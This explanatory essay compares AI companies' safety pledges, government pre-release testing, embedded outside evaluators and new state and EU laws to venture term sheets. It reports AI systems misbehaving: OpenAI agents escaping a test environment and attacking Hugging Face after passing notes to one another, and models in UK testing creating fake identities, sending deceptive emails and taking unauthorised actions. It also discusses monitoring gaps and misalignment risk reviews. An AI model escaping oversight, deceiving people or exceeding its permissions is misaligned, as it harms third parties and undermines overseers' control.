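The best-known written example comes from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He later explained that he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of the exchange, but a reader in 2023 could easily have thought he was also saying the lines would stay fixed.

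Drake Thomas, another employee, provides better evidence. He supports the new version and thinks the quotation from Hubinger is a bad example, but Mowshowitz quotes him as conceding that Anthropic and many of its staff showed poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. Thomas includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

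It is harder to establish how much people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic used it to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He also thought it had strengthened the case for voluntary commitments when governments might have passed tougher laws. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, but said the aim had been to make such rules easier to turn into law by showing that they worked. Karnofsky has seen many general claims that people relied on the promise, but few details of who promised what to whom.

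The timing also supports the critics. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. So for about a year, employees could see that Anthropic might drop its central promise, while outsiders had only the published policy.

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He now thinks the company should say what it "intends" to do and stop using the word "commitment".

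Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after studying the new version, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because the risk reports would reveal more about models used inside the company. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

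That verdict about the new policy seems about right, but it doesn't settle the complaint about the old one. Anthropic had good reasons to change course, but it had also benefited from letting people think it wouldn't.

### How the policy compares with a term sheet

Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to withdraw the promise, whereas a founder who wants to leave a no-shop early needs the investor's consent. The people who cared most about the promise, including some Anthropic employees, could complain or resign, but they had no right to block the change or to demand something in return.

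The Trust comes closest to being a counterparty. Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and the Trust can request a review of a risk report. But the board can remove those powers by amending the policy again, after consulting the Trust.

Anyone who relied on the promise is also in a weaker position than PharmAthene was against SIGA. For example, an engineer who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause would have no obvious contract to sue on. A promissory estoppel claim would probably fail too, because the policy openly allowed for revision.

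The history of the policy fits what Hwang found about ordinary deals, where parties tend to keep terms that match what they already expect to do. Anthropic kept the less demanding part of its promise, the ASL-3 safeguards, and dropped the more demanding parts before they fell due. The policy also resembles a pre-emptive term sheet, which an investor signs before investigating the company. In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time it reached them. When it looked more closely at what those levels would require, it withdrew its promise to pause.

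Anthropic's promise had to last much longer than a founder's promise in a term sheet. A founder who signs a term sheet gives up other offers for about a month. Anthropic's promise had no end date, so it had to hold through two and a half years of growing competition and a change of government in Washington.

### How well the replacement duties have worked

Anthropic has so far kept to its new timetable. It published the first risk report with version 3.0 in February and the second in August, just under six months later. In the second report, which is 186 pages long, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

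The risk report also contained some embarrassing admissions. Besides the gap in the classifiers, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses a case where AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and another where Anthropic mistakenly trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much, but now says he was wrong because they reveal so much new information. A company that only had to declare whether a model had passed a threshold might not have published any of this.

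The reports are less convincing as proof that the models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic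 left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

This matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. That claim weakens as the models become more capable, and according to METR, the other parts of the argument are not yet strong enough to replace it.

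METR's review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. The policy describes a more independent review, in which the reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish freely. Anthropic has to arrange one only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic did more than it had promised by inviting METR in earlier, and it has since given some of METR's staff much wider access.

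Wider access has not always meant that the public learns more. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

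A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the company may have been at or near the point where Appendix A starts to matter, and would have been relying on its own judgement to decide. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. A reviewer who concluded that the risk was high could say so publicly, but that finding alone would not oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

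## Government and outside testing before release as a short stand-still

A promise to hold a model back for 30 days of outside testing should be much easier to keep than Anthropic's old promise to pause for as long as its safeguards fell short, because it costs less and has an end date. Since 2024 the US government has signed agreements to test models before release, and in 2026 it designed a 30-day window for this testing. Judging by its public terms, the window differs from a stand-still clause because developers offer only to give the government access to their models, not to wait for the results.

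### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The full text of the agreements isn't public. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) points out that the press release did not define a serious finding or explain what would happen if a company ignored one.

A similar promise to the British government had produced mixed results. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared a model before launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

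The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the two agreements. They continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* attributes the new agreements to pressure on the companies after the "Mythos crisis", alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models.

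CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. One stated aim of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

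The agreements have been fairly durable, outlasting a change of president and a change in the agency's purpose. The agency itself has been less stable. Axios reports that one director was pushed out after four days, and The Next Web reports that another head resigned after three months. The agreements have probably lasted partly because they require little of the companies, which gain expert testing and good relations with the government and keep control over the release date.

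### The 30-day window in the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the models with the most advanced hacking abilities. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days, which is also the usual length of a no-shop clause in a venture term sheet.

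The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still be within the limit. But industry officials argued about the maximum, which suggests they expected the government to use most of it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the full period.

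Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. A developer can ask whether a model still under development will qualify. The 30 days are counted back from a release, so in practice they start when the developer gives the government access, not when the director decides that the model is covered.

It is less clear which release the 30-day window precedes. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the government gets access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early. The public launch could then come weeks later. Journalists have usually counted the 30 days back from the public release, which would give the testers less time.

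Suppose the fictional developer Corvane gives officials access to a new model on 1 September and plans to share it with trusted partners on 1 October. On 10 September a rival launches something similar, and Corvane decides to release its own model at once. Morrison Foerster's summary of the order describes nothing that would prevent this. Giving officials access is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance". Corvane would still be free to release the model if it waited and testers told it on 20 September that the model could hack into a bank. By contrast, a founder who accepted a rival offer on day 10 of a no-shop would usually be in breach of contract.

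The order's firmest terms concern secrecy. They call for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, how the government may use the model, and the risk that an insider leaks it. These protections mostly restrain the government, which will hold a company's most valuable product, perhaps with the safeguards turned off. They protect the company being checked, whereas the binding clauses in the NVCA term sheet protect the investor, who does the checking. Whether a court could enforce the order's protections depends on what each developer and the government sign.

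### The framework the White House kept private

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and on 4 August the White House went through the text with a larger group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

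The public cannot read the framework. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework, and many observers had expected to see the details. When the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, an official told Axios that the details being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House would not say then how it would disclose results, which measures it would use or when the tests would begin, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported after a meeting on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details.

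Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, although a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it in a high-security environment and log all access in detail.

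One reported term comes close to a real stand-still. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, though it may refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model while the government examined it. Many earlier proposals for AI governance overlooked such internal use.

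Critics had opposing objections to the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, feared that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

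McGuire and Thierer could both be right, because a framework can have no legal force and still be risky to refuse if the same government can restrict a company's products in other ways. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but says it creates a "government-managed pre-release review window".

Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking compliance the way the Midas Project did with xAI's public deadline. Outsiders would not know if a developer gave the government two days instead of thirty.

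Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The exclusion also gives a developer of closed models less reason to wait, since some of its competitors face no review.

### Whether testing delayed or changed a release in 2026

The clearest government intervention of 2026 relied on a legal power that Anthropic could not simply decline, rather than on a voluntary promise. In June, about two months before officials finished the framework, the government "effectively" took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, according to Forlini. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Forlini does not say whether a government test prompted the controls.

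The episode may still help to explain why companies cooperate, because after June a developer deciding whether to share a model early knew that the government might restrict the model anyway. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and later that month Google said that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini reports no delay to either model and no change in response to a test, so these cases are evidence that developers give early access, but not that they delay releases.

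CAISI's evaluations don't settle the question either. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but no example of a developer that fixed or held back a model because of one. Such cases may well exist but go unreported, since a company has little reason to advertise that its model failed a national security test.

Testing just before release also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants outside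 testers to work inside the companies throughout development.

Starting earlier has its own risks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some of their safeguards. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, and the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Security terms in a testing agreement therefore protect the public as well as the developer's secrets.

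### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised much the same on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

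Anthropic acted within about a month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk teams have. It compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four, gives the fullest public account of the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

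| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
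| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

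OpenAI's other two agreements have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, under the rules in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

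Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

None of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the looser pledge in the White House accord but has not kept Altman's, and he hopes the pilot is a step towards doing so. Altman's promise was more specific and harder to keep, and its wording made the shortfall easy to spot.

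OpenAI and Transluce say they "intend" to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They have not settled the details, so a court would probably treat this as an agreement to agree. Still, it is one of the few AI safety arrangements that resemble the normal use of a term sheet, in which two named parties start with something small and plan a larger deal.

The evaluators are in a weak position if a company wants them to leave, unlike bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close socially to Anthropic's staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,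 the companies had a "silent exit option".

### What the procedural terms add to the promise

Binding confidentiality rules make it easier for a company to keep a promise of access, because without them it could reasonably refuse to show outsiders its training data or an unreleased model. The evaluators' agreements are also more likely to be enforceable than a public pledge, because they have named parties and each side gives the other something. A company that promises only to "work with independent evaluators" can decide later what that means, whereas Apollo Research has a set period, a list of questions and an agreed right to publish.

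The right to disclose interference may be the most useful of these terms. After Anthropic redacted parts of the October study of automated research, METR used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That disclosure led Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, to write to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended them on the same grounds as before and refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee still got a public explanation, which Anthropic might never have given if METR had been obliged to keep quiet about the redactions.

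These terms govern what people can learn about a model but give the evaluators no power over when a company releases it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it cannot use its report to warn the public about such a model before launch. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could raise concerns earlier. Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model do not depend on METR's approval either.

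The best evidence that outside testing changed a developer's behaviour concerns how OpenAI monitors training. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In October 2026 METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now says it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It may have planned this anyway, but the testers had found a specific gap that OpenAI could close without delaying a product.

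## When a law or a regulator makes a pledge binding

Outside evaluators can report a broken pledge, but they can't fine the developer. Governments can impose fines, and some have begun to turn voluntary pledges into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. A European code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. All three build on the safety framework, a document that developers first published by choice.

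These rules suggest a partial answer to the objection that an AI pledge leads to no later contract. Perhaps the law itself serves as the definitive agreement, written by a legislature, sometimes years after the pledge. The new rules can make a developer follow its published commitments, but the American ones also let the developer choose those commitments and change them later.

### What California, New York and the EU require

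The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law made this practice mandatory for large frontier developers, which must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

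The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of models that only the company's staff use. The law does not set the thresholds, and the ten subjects do not include conditions for a pause. The strongest promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, is therefore enforceable in California only if a developer writes it into its framework.

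SB 53 is stricter about reports on individual models. A developer must publish one by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google could not easily have released Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users and published the safety report weeks later. Calling the release "experimental" would probably not have helped, because the only exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

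A developer may weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. If a developer shortens its testing period on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 2 March, the wording seems to give it until 31 March to publish both. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

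An earlier, tougher draft of the law would have required yearly outside audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own frameworks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require these audits. Later amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

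The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* largely copies California's law, with the same finding about voluntary frameworks, the same duty to comply with one, and the same 30-day rule for changes. New York's maximum penalties also fell by 90% before the law was final, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

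The main difference from California is that New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules and almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity. New York could therefore end up demanding more than California without passing another law.

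The European code works differently because it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a tool for showing compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

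The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks for something very similar to the voluntary frameworks: tiers of risk, the safeguards needed at each tier, and an estimate of when a model will reach the next one. It does not credit those frameworks as the American legislatures do. Signatories must carry out what their frameworks describe. They may revise a framework if they record what changed and why, but it must remain "at least state-of-the-art". They must also review it at least once a year and note every time they failed to follow it.

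The European framework goes to the Commission's AI Office, unredacted, within five working days of being finalised. Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, but if its models are powerful enough for the chapter to apply, it may have given the AI Office one that the public has not seen.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice it builds on | Published safety frameworks | Published safety frameworks | Safety frameworks, sent to the regulator |
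| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| May it weaken the framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Only if the result is still state-of-the-art |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General, alongside the new office | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | For breaching the Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
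| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The European penalty, under Article 101 of the AI Act, can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. Departing from the code presumably would not be conclusive proof of a breach, since following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

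### Whether these rules are a definitive agreement

A definitive agreement normally carries over the main terms of the term sheet and then replaces it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead leave the main terms to the developer and keep its framework in force as the document it must follow.

SB 53 and the European code resemble the bridge loan agreement between SIGA and PharmAthene. That contract gave legal weight to an attached term sheet marked "non binding", much as SB 53 gives legal weight to a framework that a company once called voluntary. But a developer in California can rewrite its framework without anyone's consent, whereas SIGA needed PharmAthene's agreement to change the term sheet. The European code is closer to a negotiated contract because it adds a minimum standard that the developer did not write.

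These laws also came about differently from a deal negotiated between an investor and a founder. The companies that signed the White House pledge said they would keep it until regulations took effect, but they had no duty to help write any. OpenAI, one of the signatories, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill and signed SB 53 only after its sponsors had softened it in response to industry objections. In July 2023, nobody could have known whether a law would follow, or that the first would arrive in California more than two years later.

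### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released without safeguards that critics thought the model's cybersecurity rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project considered this a breach of OpenAI's framework and therefore of the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

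OpenAI argued that only models able to work independently for long periods needed the safeguards, so its defence depended on this model lacking that ability. OpenAI's tests had not shown the ability, but the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, rejected OpenAI's claim that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

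OpenAI's good faith might not protect it if the critics are right about the wording. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was honest and reasonable, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misreads its own promise could still owe a penalty, although a court might read unclear wording in its favour. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation.

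The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a different weakness in the law. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, this duty did not cover the attack, because it applies to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

That reading is probably right, but the text leaves some room for argument. One category of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and hadn't asked them to leave the test environment. A prosecutor would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

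State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished. In August OpenAI itself asked California to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. An expert told Fortune that OpenAI might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors and improve its own standing after the attack. Both motives may be real, but whether the amendment is a good idea doesn't depend on them.

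By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a fine under SB 53. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had been able to enforce the EU rules on these models for only four months.

### Why enforcement can lead a company to promise less

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to make a weaker one. Suppose Corvane's framework promises outside testers 30 days with each new model before release. If Corvane releases a model after ten days, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. A rival whose framework promises only "appropriate" outside testing could release after ten days and probably still comply with the law.

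Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies at minimum to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it as needed. He meant to show how embarrassing a breach would be, but his description also implies that a company can avoid a breach by putting little in its plan.

It is hard to tell whether companies have responded this way. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with "public goals" in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But it gave other reasons, and staff had been discussing something similar since at least January 2025, before California passed the law. In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill, xAI described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Vague wording was common before anyone could enforce it, so competition and uncertainty about future models probably explain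 much of it.

The small penalty also limits the problem, because a frontier developer is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy just to avoid a $1 million fine. But the same fine gives it little reason to keep a promise that has become expensive. Raising the maximum fine to $100 million would strengthen both the incentive to comply with the framework and the incentive to weaken it beforehand.

The Delaware court addressed a similar worry in the SIGA case by punishing only departures made in bad faith. Legislators can also set a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a company can't escape the duty by promising less. The European code's "state-of-the-art" requirement is meant to do this, but the standard depends partly on what other developers do. If they all become more cautious about what they promise, the state of the art may not advance much.

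Three proposals in the US Congress would rely less on companies' own promises. The AI policy publication Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders.

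A developer could not avoid these powers by publishing a vaguer framework, because the regulator would be judging the model. That would solve most of the incentive problem, but the arrangement would no longer resemble a term sheet, because the government would set its own conditions for release whatever the company had promised. None of the proposals had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

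### False promises under consumer protection law

A company can also break the law by making a false public promise, even when no contract or AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show the company intended to deceive them, or that a particular customer lost money. An FTC case therefore avoids two of the biggest obstacles to a contract suit over an AI pledge, the lack of a counterparty and the lack of a provable loss.

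The FTC has used this law against companies that broke their published privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of doing so, and Facebook accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The order mattered more than the original promise because it allowed the FTC to seek heavy penalties for a second lapse.

Under this approach, the law is better at punishing companies that misdescribe their conduct than at holding them to a plan. "We test our models in a sealed environment" describes what a company does now, and an investigator can check whether it is true. "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" is about the future. It may be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or goes on advertising it after quietly dropping it. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is harder to penalize.

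In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of AI developers for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

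Several states have gone further and sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, describes a suit that eight attorneys general filed on 14 October, four months after Florida sued. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped users who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. These claims concern a consumer product and its advertising, which this kind of law commonly covers.

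### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit of 16 November is a more direct test of safety promises. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that those assurances were misleading, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

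OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some of what the state alleges is already public knowledge, while its most important claims are still unproven.

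| Allegation | What else is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announced this itself on 21 July |
| OpenAI did not monitor its agents adequately | METR found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began its tests |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to his office |
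| OpenAI's public assurances were misleading | Bonta has yet to prove this |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Bonta has yet to prove this |
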